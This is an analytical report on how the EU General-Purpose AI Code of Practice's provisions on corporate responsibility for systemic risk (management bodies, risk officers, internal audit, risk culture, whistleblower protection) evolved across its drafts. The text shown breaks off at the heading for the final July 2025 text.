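# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code's rules on responsibility for systemic risk changed between the first draft and the final text

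## The Code and its first draft of November 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and often serve as the basis for other companies' products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A provider that signs the Code, called a Signatory, commits to following it. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of such models. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter, is for the few whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

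Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The experts published the first version, which was three sentences long, in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and then rewrote it three times.

### What the AI Act requires and what a code adds

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli used the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations to identify the models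 concerned. Only a handful reached it in late 2024.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of these models have four duties on top of those that apply to every provider of general-purpose AI models. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources. They must track, document and report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

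Article 55(1) places all four duties on the provider, meaning the company as a whole, and does not mention a board, an executive or a responsible officer. The closest the Act comes is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law without imposing duties. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, gives risk-management policies as an example of how providers might handle systemic risk, and "accountability and governance processes" as an example of such policies. The chairs cited Article 55(1) and this recital as the basis for their rules on ownership of risk. The recital shows that the legislators had governance in mind, but an example within an example is a weak basis for rules on how a company should arrange its leadership.

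Codes of practice are meant to turn these general duties into steps a company can take. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, encourages and facilitates their drafting. The codes should cover measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, in proportion to the risk. They should contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate", and the KPIs must reflect differences in size and capacity between participants.

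The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), objected that the first draft also introduced obligations that the Act does not contain. This objection is partly fair on ownership of risk, since Article 55 does not require a company to give its board a role. But a duty to mitigate risk is hard to carry out if no one in particular is responsible for it, and the recital also supports assigning that responsibility.

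Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. Under the EU AI Act, providers who follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that the Commission has requested and accepted) must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories can rely on the Code instead, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty, but they do not get immunity. The chairs wrote in the preamble to the first draft that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The EU legislators confirmed this in July 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act. They stated that codes, unlike harmonised standards, do not grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the EU, 2026). They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Caroli had expected in 2024 that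 this power would make the Code work much like a harmonised standard.

The Act's own duties bind everyone and have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models in August 2026, and gains it for older models in August 2027.

### The chairs and the drafting rounds

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 of them attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page on the process. They split into four working groups: transparency and copyright, assessment of systemic risk, technical mitigation, and governance. For each group the AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs from among independent experts who had applied. The European Commission had described their task in the call as synthesising what participants submitted. In practice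 they also wrote the text. Marietje Schaake chaired Working Group 4, on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. ("The chairs" here means all thirteen experts, vice-chairs included.)

The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024 (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). According to Caroli, model providers made up 4 percent of participants at the opening meeting, other industry 21 percent, and academics and individual experts more than two thirds. Before there were successive drafts to compare, Caroli predicted that the workshops would nonetheless matter most, because the companies attending them would be the ones that had to carry out the rules.

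The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. It drew on nearly 430 responses to a public consultation and on the October workshop. Working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the full plenary met on 22 November, with written comments due by 28 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants sent 354 written submissions, the Commission reported in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), published alongside the second draft on 19 December.

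The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but it appeared on 11 March. The Act's deadline for the finished Code was 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July.

### Running a company and overseeing it

A company's leadership sets strategy and runs the business day to day, which is its executive function. It also oversees the people who do this work, questions their decisions and replaces them if necessary, which is its supervisory function. Rules about responsibility for risk usually involve both functions, because the people who take a risk are poorly placed to judge alone whether it is acceptable.

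Countries divide these jobs differently. In a two-board system, company law gives them to separate boards. A German public company, for example, has a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees the first, and nobody may sit on both. In a one-board system, common in the United States and Britain, a single board of directors is responsible for everything. It normally hands daily business to executives, some of whom may also be directors, and spends most of its time on oversight.

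This difference had already caused trouble in EU rules on the governance of banks. The European Banking Federation, a trade association, argued in EBF (2017), a response to draft guidelines, that the law in one-board systems treats the board as a single inseparable body, all of whose members perform both functions. It asked for wording that would suit every national system, including hybrids. In a later response, the EBF added that in such systems it is not feasible to give some duties only to the non-executive members. As a banking lobby, the EBF has reasons to want looser rules, but its legal point holds, because a duty addressed to "the board" falls on different people in different countries, and in a two-board company it is unclear which board the drafters mean. Drafters can avoid this problem by writing the rule around the function and letting each company work out which of its organs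 performs it. The chairs were still writing about executives and boards in November 2024, but moved in that direction in December, when they took up the term "management body".

### Measure 15: systemic risk ownership

The first draft has three layers, consisting of Measures, the Sub-Measures that carry them out, and KPIs to show whether a company has met them. From the second draft onwards, the chairs renamed Measures "Commitments" and Sub-Measures "Measures". The governance rules begin with Measure 15, "Systemic risk ownership". Signatories would commit to "adequate ownership regarding systemic risk at all organizational levels", including the executive and board levels, to assess systemic risks and mitigate them proportionally.

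Under Sub-Measure 15.1, Signatories would allocate responsibility and resources at the executive level for addressing the systemic risks their models produce. Under Sub-Measure 15.2, they would do the same at the board level "(or equivalent)" for overseeing those risks, "such as by establishing a risk committee". A risk committee is a group of board members who examine risks in more depth than the full board has time for.

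The first draft already explicitly separates management from oversight, with executives addressing the risks and the board overseeing how they do it. Its only allowance for different kinds of company is the phrase "or equivalent". In a company with two boards, a reader would have to infer from "oversight" that the chairs meant the supervisory board.

The undertaking itself would have required a Signatory to place responsibility and resources at both levels. The chairs offered a risk committee only as one way of doing this, although Caroli's analysis lists it among the draft's requirements. A company could instead have complied by giving the task to its full board or to an existing audit committee.

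The Measure's commitment extends to "all organizational levels", but both of its Sub-Measures concern the top of the company. They give no guidance on what ownership would mean for a head of research or for the team that tests a model before release. The chairs also did not specify what kind of resources they meant, so either a budget line or a staff of fifty would have counted.

The chairs put two open questions to stakeholders under Measure 15. The first was whether the Sub-Measures should vary with the provider's size or other relevant characteristics, and if so how. The chairs had already accepted the principle, since their drafting plan called for KPIs that reflect differences in size and capacity, and they promised simplified ways of complying for small and medium enterprises and start-ups where appropriate. But they had not worked out how to apply it to company leadership. A start-up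 may have two founders who are its executives and also make up most of its board, which makes it hard to separate those who address a risk from those who oversee the work. The chairs also assumed when writing the draft that only a small number of companies would provide models with systemic risk, and warned that they might have to change it significantly if the number grew.

Their second question was whether there should be "more, or other, examples" of what might count as adherence to Measure 15. The draft gave only one example, the risk committee, which concerned the board rather than the executive level.

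### Measure 16: a yearly report to the board

Measure 16 concerns the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a Signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk. Under Sub-Measure 16.1, Signatories would assess their Framework every year, taking their planned activities into account, and present the documented assessment to the board or equivalent.

The assessment had to cover both adherence, meaning whether the company does what its Framework commits it to do, and adequacy, meaning whether the Framework itself is good enough. The chairs had not settled how to judge adequacy. They asked stakeholders how to define it "in this context" and which specific questions the assessment should answer. They also left open who would carry out the assessment, so the executives responsible for the Framework could have assessed their own work. The board had to be shown the result but did not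 have to approve it or respond to it.

### What the draft left out

The first draft does not define "adequate ownership", the central term of Measure 15. The chairs wrote in their drafting plan that providers should have as clear an understanding as possible of how to satisfy the Sub-Measures. Measure 15 was unfinished by that standard, because a company and the AI Office could have interpreted "adequate" differently, and there was no KPI to settle the matter.

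In the first draft, no officer is responsible for systemic risk. The closest provision is Sub-Measure 18.1, under which Signatories would designate staff only to handle serious-incident reporting. The same gap matters more in Measure 14. Signatories would set up a process for deciding whether to proceed with developing or deploying a model, and would state when people outside the company have a say, but the chairs did not specify who inside the company would decide.

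The draft does not mention internal audit either, a unit that checks on other departments and normally reports to the board. It did provide for some independent checks. Under Measure 17, outside experts would have tested models and possibly reviewed the Framework. Another provision called for an internal review of each model's safety report, or an external one where the risk was more severe. These checks mostly covered models and documents, and a board could not have learned from them whether the people assigned to manage systemic risk were doing it properly.

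The first draft did not mention risk culture, the habits and incentives that shape how staff treat risk, but it contained a separate measure on whistleblowing.

The chairs explained at the front of the draft why it was so brief. They wanted broad agreement on the Code's structure and principles before they filled it in. They had also had "insufficient time" to consider detailed proposals properly, since work had begun only in October. They planned to write the details last so that these would reflect the latest developments. They added that where KPIs were missing, this was due to the time constraints and the draft's high-level nature, and that they had made no final decision to leave them out.

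These reasons apply to the whole document, and the chairs gave none specific to Measure 15. Other parts were much more developed. Measure 10, on collecting evidence about a model's risks, already had nine Sub-Measures, and under Measure 11 Signatories would revisit their risk assessment at least every six months while a model was in use. The chairs said they had included "some glimpses of more concrete provisions" to show what later drafts might look like. They included none for ownership of risk, so stakeholders had to comment on it with little idea of how demanding the final rule would be.

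## The December 2024 draft: management bodies, risk officers and internal audit

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced Measure 15 with Commitment 14, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation". Signatories would clearly allocate "appropriate levels of responsibility and resources" across the company, including to the management body (the organ or organs that run the company and oversee how it is run) and to "product, development, and other relevant operational teams". The first draft had mentioned all organisational levels but set out duties only for executives and the board.

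The December 2024 draft dropped the undefined phrase "adequate ownership". It used "appropriate", which is hardly more precise, although the chairs said that what is appropriate depends on the company's complexity, its governance structure and the systemic risks its models might pose.

The chairs also merged the separate Sub-Measures for executives and the board into this single Commitment and put no Measures under it. Their drafting plan allowed Commitments to be fairly general, so most of the practical detail was in the KPIs, the least settled part of the draft.

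### "Management body" instead of "board"

Commitment 14 does not define "management body", a term EU financial supervisors also use. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ESMA final report on supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) uses the term for the "body or bodies" that set a firm's strategy and oversee its decisions, including the people who effectively direct the business. Under that definition, the two boards of a German company together form its management body.

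The chairs divided the management body's work into a supervisory function and a "management function", their name for the executive function. This wording suits companies with one board or two, but the draft gives one-board companies no guidance on which directors should supervise.

The chairs cited Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent for the term. The article refers to the management body's "supervisory and managerial functions". Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires very large platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of that function reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without its approval. The management body must approve the company's risk policies at least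 once a year, take an active part in risk management decisions and make sure that this work has adequate resources.

Apart from the point about resources, Commitment 14 has almost none of this. A company could dismiss its risk officer without asking its supervisory board, and the management body would not have to approve a risk policy. The chairs had cited the article only for its terminology and had not promised more, but a stricter model already existed in EU law. Commitment 14 also lacks a safeguard found in ESMA's *Supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), under which executives may not interfere when internal control staff contact the management body in its supervisory function.

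### The Three Lines model

Two of the KPIs cite the Three Lines model, a scheme for dividing responsibility for risk within an organisation. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, published the model as a position paper (IIA, 2020) and revised it in September 2024, which is why the chairs cite it as a 2024 paper. The IIA replaced the paper with a new statement in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*.

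In the version that the chairs used, the IIA assigns the first line to the people who deliver the organisation's products and services. They take risks in their work and remain responsible for managing them. Specialists in the second line give them expertise and support, monitor what they do and challenge it. Internal auditors form the third line and check independently whether governance and risk management are adequate. Above them, a governing body, usually a board, delegates work to management and receives reports from management and the auditors.

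In an AI company, the team that trains a model would be in the first line, a risk department that sets rules for testing the model in the second, and auditors who check whether the company followed those rules in the third.

The auditors are separate because risk specialists take part in management's decisions. According to the IIA, this means the specialists are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Auditors protect their independence by staying out of these decisions and declining to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. A company with a large risk department may therefore still have nobody who can give its board an independent assessment of that department.

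Commitment 14 follows this division closely, as the table shows.

| Role in the IIA's model | Wording of Commitment 14 | Indicator for larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| First line: deliver products and manage their risks | "core business activities that may produce systemic risk" | None specific to these teams |
| Second line: support, monitor and challenge | "overseeing, implementing, and supporting" risk assessment and mitigation | Chief Risk Officer with a risk function (KPI 14.1) |
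| Third line: check independently | "independent assurance of the adequacy of risk assessment and mitigation" | Internal audit (KPI 14.2) |
| Governing body: oversee the whole | Management body in its supervisory function | Audit or risk committee, for example (KPI 14.2) |

The draft did not match the IIA's approach exactly. It grouped "implementing" risk mitigation with overseeing and supporting it, whereas the IIA leaves operating teams to manage risk. A product team could therefore read the draft as making safety mainly the risk department's job. The Commitment's opening sentence did give product and development teams their own responsibility, but no KPI was specific to them.

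The IIA's model is also less prescriptive than the KPIs that cite it. Its "lines" are roles, not departments. Each organisation decides how to assign them, and one team may combine the first two. The IIA mentions a chief risk officer only as a post that some organisations have.

### The three potential KPIs

KPI 14.1 covers the management function. A larger company would have a Chief Risk Officer "(or equivalent)", who "supports and oversees" its management of systemic risk and has a risk function with enough staff. In a small or medium enterprise (SME), a specific member of the executive team would be responsible for risk management and have enough staff, time and support to do the job.

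The SME's executive is responsible for managing risk, while the larger company's risk officer supports and oversees other people who do so. This division of roles is consistent with the IIA's model, but a large company could have met the indicator without naming the executive responsible for managing the risk. The chairs also did not state whom the risk officer should report to. The IIA would allow the officer to report directly to the governing body, and notes that some regulators require this.

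Under KPI 14.2, specific individuals would have the responsibility and resources to oversee how the company manages systemic risk. They could sit on a risk or audit committee, and the chairs suggested that an external audit report could help to meet this indicator. The overseers would also receive the information they need, including everything the company documents so that the AI Office or national authorities can request it. Under the first draft, the only document a board was sure to receive was the yearly assessment of the Framework.

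The KPI has separate versions by company size, but both give oversight to a subset of the management body in its supervisory function. The main difference is that a larger company would also have an internal audit function "that reports directly to them". Direct reporting makes it harder for executives to soften or delay bad news about their own work. The IIA goes further by giving the governing body control over the audit plan, its funding, and the hiring and firing of the head of audit.

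KPI 14.3 is the weakest of the three. A company would meet it if the assessment under Commitment 15 concluded that the company had allocated appropriate levels of responsibility and resources. The company's own staff could carry out that assessment. The chairs' questions for it include one on whether resources are still proportional to the risk, but none directly on whether the right people are responsible. KPI 14.3 therefore leaves the company mostly free to decide what "appropriate" means.

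The chairs headed all three "Potential Key Performance Indicators" and wrote that the KPIs in this draft were "subject to review and revision". Participants could comment until 15 January 2025, and the European Commission scheduled a meeting of Working Group 4 for the next day. A Signatory without a Chief Risk Officer would have missed an indicator but not necessarily broken its Commitment. The chairs expected the final Code to contain more detailed KPIs, but they removed all KPIs in the next draft.

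The requirement for independent assurance was firmer because it was in the text of the Commitment itself. Every Signatory would have had to make someone responsible for it, and only the form, such as an internal audit department, was left to the indicators. SMEs were not exempt, although a company too small to employ its own auditor could presumably have used an outside one.

### Risk culture

Risk culture appears in this draft for the first time. The chairs described a healthy risk culture as including "the tone from the top", open communication and challenge, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Their examples of such incentives were rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally.

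Signatories were only "encouraged" to promote such a culture, so a company could have ignored the paragraph and still complied. None of the KPIs measured culture. Yet incentives may matter as much as organisational structure, because a risk officer will learn little from developers whose bonuses depend on releasing a model on time.

### The chairs' explanation

In a box after Commitment 14, the chairs explained their changes. In response to feedback, they had refined the language to accommodate different organisational structures, since companies may divide responsibility across various levels. They had adopted the term "management body" in line with established usage, such as in the Digital Services Act. They had combined the Measures into one Commitment to fit different governance models, "including those without distinct board and executive functions". They had also added KPIs and "voluntary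 measures" in response to suggestions for robust oversight, such as internal audit and a healthy risk culture.

Three of these four points are about flexibility, and companies did gain some. They could fit the rules to their own legal structure and scale their arrangements to their complexity and risks, and SMEs had simpler indicators. But merging the Measures changed less than the box suggests, because a Signatory still had to allocate responsibility and resources for both running the company and overseeing it, and the KPIs were split in the same way as the old Sub-Measures.

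Commitment 14 would have required Signatories to allocate responsibility to product and development teams whether or not they already worked that way, although the box also presents this spread of responsibility across levels as an accommodation. The box does not mention the Chief Risk Officer or the Three Lines model, which had the most influence on the new text. For a large company, Commitment 14 was more adaptable than Measure 15 but also more demanding, and it would have been even more demanding if the KPIs were kept.

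The explanation is hard to check against what stakeholders asked for, because the survey on the first draft promised confidentiality and outsiders depend on responses that participants published themselves. In one of these, the app developers' trade association ACT The App Association (2024) argued that the Code "should not prescribe that boards create AI risk committees", which it considered especially burdensome for SMEs. It wanted the whole Sub-Measure on boards removed and left the comment boxes on the executive level empty.

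The committee had only ever been an example, but ACT objected to it as a requirement. ACT made a better argument in reply to the chairs' question about adding more examples, warning that these would become "de facto one-size-fits-all steps" for companies inside and outside the Code. This is plausible, since a company that wants to avoid a dispute with its regulator will tend to copy the arrangements named in the text. The chairs allowed for size and risk, as ACT had asked, but they kept the committee as an example and added a risk officer and internal audit.

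Other published responses focused on outside scrutiny or technical matters. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, called for accredited third-party evaluators without conflicts of interest, and its summary of its recommendations does not mention boards. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a society of computing professionals, made twelve recommendations in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), none of them on Measure 15. The requests for internal audit and a healthy risk culture must have come from other submissions among the 354 or from the meetings.

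### Decisions and six-monthly assessments

Two neighbouring Commitments gave the management body tasks to go with its new responsibility. Under Commitment 13, a Signatory's Framework would describe how decisions to develop or deploy a model are "escalated through the organisation, including its management body". The chairs still let each company choose who makes the final decision.

Commitment 15 replaced the yearly assessment of the Framework with more frequent ones. Six months after placing a model on the market, a Signatory would check whether it had adhered to the Framework. It would check whether the Framework was adequate within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met, or would meet, the criteria for systemic risk, or every six months if that came sooner. The chairs encouraged additional reviews after serious incidents or significant changes in the risk landscape. The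 KPI was slightly stricter, with both assessments due every six months.

The chairs also answered their earlier question about what adequacy means. Assessors would ask whether the Framework was detailed enough, whether it allowed for uncertainty, whether there was strong reason to expect the company to follow it over the next nine months, and whether its policies, resources and mitigations were proportional to the risks of the models planned for that period. To assess adherence, they would compare the company's actions with its Framework and its report on the model.

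The company's own staff or outsiders could carry out the assessments. The draft named internal audit only as an example, so the people who ran the Framework could still have assessed it themselves. The results would go to the management body in its supervisory function, a clearer recipient than the first draft's "board or equivalent". The draft did not require that body to respond, although under one potential KPI the company would resolve any concerns before releasing the model or before the next assessment, whichever came first.

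The chairs wrote that they had clarified the scope, method and timing of the assessments in response to feedback, and that they did not intend to create new standards for the Framework. The adequacy assessment was meant to show companies where their practices fell short while they could still adjust them during a model's development. That is a good reason to link an assessment to the notification, which can come before a model is finished. The chairs gave no separate reason for moving from yearly assessments to one every six months.

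## The March 2025 draft: three duties and no performance indicators

The chairs removed every KPI from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. Commitment 14 became Commitment II.10, and much of the content of its KPIs moved into three new Measures. The Measures are in a separate document on safety and security, one of four listed in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

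### Why the KPIs disappeared

The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft. They wrote that they had focused on streamlining the Code's structure, clarifying and simplifying it, and adding essential details. Their only comment on the KPIs was that the draft did not include them and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025), a briefing for the British trade association techUK, called this a major change.

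Under the reporting rules, a Signatory would document in its Framework how it complies with all sixteen Commitments on systemic risk, including II.10. It would give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of any update. The AI Office could therefore see who is responsible for systemic risk at each company and ask for clarification.

The drafting plan contains a better argument against KPIs, although the chairs did not link it to them. The plan calls for Measures that are hard to circumvent and that avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". For example, one KPI in the second draft set larger companies a target of spending 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, which a company might have met by relabelling existing work. The argument applies less to the KPIs on responsibility, which mostly described posts and reporting lines, though a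 company can appoint a risk officer in name only.

The chairs gave reasons specific to II.10. Some stakeholders had found Commitment 14 too prescriptive, partly because they read its KPIs as compulsory, which the chairs said "was not our intention in drafting". Others had asked which existing standards a company could use to show compliance. The chairs responded to both by stating the goal first and then describing "specific (though not exclusive)" ways to meet it.

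### The three duties

Under Commitment II.10, Signatories would:

1. clearly define and allocate responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation";
2. allocate appropriate resources to those who hold these responsibilities;
3. promote a healthy risk culture.

In December the chairs had only encouraged companies to promote such a culture, but under the new text a Signatory that did nothing to promote one would have broken its Commitment.

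The chairs kept the December draft's general proportionality clause, which scales responsibility and resources to the company and its risks. The clause does not mention culture, so even a company with a simple structure would have had to promote a healthy culture.

### Who oversees, owns, monitors and checks

Measure II.10.1 lists four responsibilities that every Signatory "shall" define: overseeing the company's work on systemic risk, owning (that is, managing) the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Signatories would divide these, as appropriate, among the management body in both its functions, operational teams, and any internal or external assurance providers. The chairs followed the Three Lines model more closely than in December, when they grouped "implementing" risk mitigation with overseeing it.

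The binding part ends there. The chairs then offered a presumption of fulfilment, which a Signatory could obtain by following any one of four existing documents:

- ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk;
- ISO 31000, a standard on risk management in general;
- the "Govern 2" part of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute;
- the IIA's Three Lines model.

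Alternatively, it could adopt all the arrangements in this table. "Executives" here means members of the management body in its management function.

| Responsibility | Larger companies | SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee | An individual member of the committee is enough |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as a Head of Research or Head of Product, and operational managers below them | Same as for larger companies |
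| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who does not also run those activities, with a central risk function | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | Someone such as a Chief Audit Executive, with an internal audit function organisationally independent of the executives | The management body in its supervisory function periodically assesses the work itself |

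These arrangements go further than the December KPIs. The heads of research and product now have a defined role alongside the risk officer and are responsible for the risks their own work creates. The risk officer may not run research or product development, so a company could not give the job to the person under the most pressure to release a model.

But the arrangements are optional, and the alternative looks much easier. A company that follows the more flexible Three Lines model would get the same presumption without necessarily having a Chief Risk Officer or a board committee. The chairs did not explain how a company would prove that it follows the model, or why following a general document should count as much as adopting their entire list. A company could also argue that some other arrangement meets the Measure, because neither option is exclusive.

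The third draft already allowed "another appropriate independent body (such as a council or board)" to replace the management body in its supervisory function. The chairs presented this as a way to fit different sizes and types of organisation. It would suit a company whose overseers sit outside its own board, for example in a parent foundation. But the chairs did not say what the body must be independent of. For oversight, their list also mentions only a committee of the management body, so a company with an outside council might have fulfilled the Measure but been unable to use the list. The chairs asked for feedback on organisational forms that the Commitment still did not fit.

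The draft also defined "management body" for the first time, as "the highest or top management levels of an institution". The definition fits executives better than it does a German supervisory board.

### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure II.10.2, the management body would oversee the allocation of resources in proportion to the level of systemic risk. The first two drafts had not specified what "resources" meant, but this one listed staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The list was introduced by "including", which the draft's glossary says marks a minimum, so Signatories would have had to consider all four. The addition of computing power is important because a team cannot test a large model without it, and the company could use the same chips to train its next model.

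The chairs set no amounts. They also dropped a guarantee in the December KPIs that overseers would receive everything the company documents for the authorities. A Signatory could again obtain a presumption of fulfilment, this time by following the relevant parts of either ISO standard or of NIST's framework.

Under Measure II.10.3, signatories would promote a healthy risk culture and take steps to ensure that those responsible for systemic risk have a "measured and balanced approach". They should not seek risk inappropriately or ignore it, but they should not be risk-averse either. In December the chairs had warned only against excessive risk-taking. The new wording reasonably describes good judgement, but an executive could also cite it when overruling a cautious colleague.

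The chairs gave five examples of signs of a healthy culture, three of them almost unchanged from the December draft. The two new ones are easier to observe. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff know the reporting channels, understand the company's Framework and feel comfortable raising concerns. The other is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on what they report.

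These two resemble KPIs, but no Signatory would have had to run a survey. A company could also have gained the presumption by following NIST's section on culture or the two ISO standards together. The chairs did not explain why they turned culture into a duty. The reasons they gave for changing II.10 were mostly about making it less prescriptive, but this change made it stricter.

### Adequacy assessments

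Commitment II.9 replaced the six-monthly assessments of the Framework. According to the chairs, many stakeholders, particularly providers, had complained that these assessments would create too much paperwork for too little gain in managing risk. These stakeholders strongly preferred assessments in response to material changes rather than at fixed intervals.

The chairs removed the separate assessment of whether a company had adhered to its Framework. The company would instead report on its adherence whenever it updated the Model Report, its document on a particular model's risks. Model Reports go to the AI Office, but Commitment II.8, which governs them, does not require the company to give them to its own management body. That body could therefore have lost a regular source of information on whether the company was following its Framework.

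They would still have received the adequacy assessments. A company would assess its whole Framework every 12 months after first releasing a model with systemic risk, or sooner if it learned of a material change that could significantly undermine the Framework. The assessment would look 12 months ahead instead of nine. The chairs pointed out that some mitigations, especially in security, can take up to a year to put in place.

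The other assessment would be specific to a model and due within four weeks of the company notifying the AI Office that the model meets, or will meet, the criteria for systemic risk. It would cover the planned techniques, the risks identified, forecasts of the model's capabilities, and the plans for assessing and mitigating risk. It would also cover dangers that could arise before release, for example if AI is making the company's researchers five times as productive. Where such dangers are significant, the company would update the assessment at development milestones if circumstances had materially changed and the last assessment was more than 12 weeks old.

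The company would give each assessment to the management body in its supervisory function, or to another appropriate independent body, within five business days of completing it. This helped overseers, who would learn about a risky model while the company was still building it, but they did not have to respond. The chairs no longer stated who should carry out the assessments, whereas in December they had mentioned internal audit as a possibility. But Signatories now committed to updating the Framework based on the findings.

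The model-specific assessment divided opinion. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing it. The submission argued that companies would have to report before they had finished training and testing a model, which would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading" picture. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before deployment, probably the same provision, but wanted it to be more robust.

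The chairs wanted to know whether a company was ready to handle the model it planned to build, and they asked only for available results and for plans "where known". The industry submission is right that an early assessment cannot determine how dangerous the finished model will be, but a board that waits for complete information may receive it too late to change the company's plans.

### From whistleblowing to non-retaliation

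The chairs had kept whistleblowing separate from responsibility for risk since the first draft, in November 2024. That draft would have committed Signatories to setting up whistleblowing channels and giving whistleblowers "appropriate" protections. The only concrete step was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one was operating. The chairs relied on Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and asked which parts of the Directive to highlight.

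The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, restated the main obligations of the EU Whistleblower Directive in Commitment 18, which applied to companies with more than 50 employees. These obligations included confidential reporting channels, an impartial person or department to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, and protection from dismissal, demotion or harassment. The chairs encouraged smaller companies to adopt similar protections and added six potential performance indicators, including one on anonymous internal channels specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk.

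In March the chairs replaced all of this with one sentence. Under Commitment II.13, Signatories would not retaliate against "any worker" who gives information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities. They would also tell workers at least once a year about the AI Office mailbox, if it exists. The Commitment has no Measures. The chairs moved their summary of the Directive into material for a possible recital.

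The chairs explained that stakeholders had feared legal ambiguity if the Code's summary differed from the Directive. Several SMEs and civil society organisations had wanted to keep a reference to the Directive, so the recital was a compromise. Others had worried that the Directive does not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. For these providers, the chairs derived a requirement they called "modest" from the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk.

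Marcus said the whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back". This is true of the Code's own text, because II.13 protected people who went to the authorities but not those who raised a concern with their manager. The draft mentioned internal reporting mainly among the signs of a healthy risk culture, which were only examples. The loss matters less at companies that the Directive covers, since it binds them whether or not they sign the Code. Workers at smaller companies gained a protection that the second draft had only encouraged.

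### What stakeholders said about governance

Commitment II.10 attracted little public comment. Marcus criticised the draft's safeguards as "considerably diluted" since November and argued that the Code mostly drew together what companies already did, but the statement did not mention II.10. Maiziere's summary of the governance rules covered Model Reports, outside experts, incident reporting and whistleblowing, but not II.10. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objects in detail to other provisions as too prescriptive, but does not mention II.10 or II.13. Its industry author probably did not find II.10 very burdensome, given how many other changes it requested.

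Other industry groups complained about the overall burden. Twelve digital associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step and its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI also complained about costly reporting and compliance in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). These objections are relevant to the chairs' decision to replace KPIs with sharper reporting, since companies could see the reporting itself as the burden.

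Critics on the other side were more concerned with rights and outside scrutiny. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of Working Group 4, warned that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the AI Act on transparency and fundamental rights. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters found that liability and the role of external evaluations were still unclear.

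The AI platform company Hugging Face was more positive about Measure II.1.2, a rule close to II.10. Under this measure, a Signatory would describe in its Framework the conditions and decision-making procedures for not proceeding with a model. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the greater transparency about how companies decide to release a model.

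## The final text of July 2025

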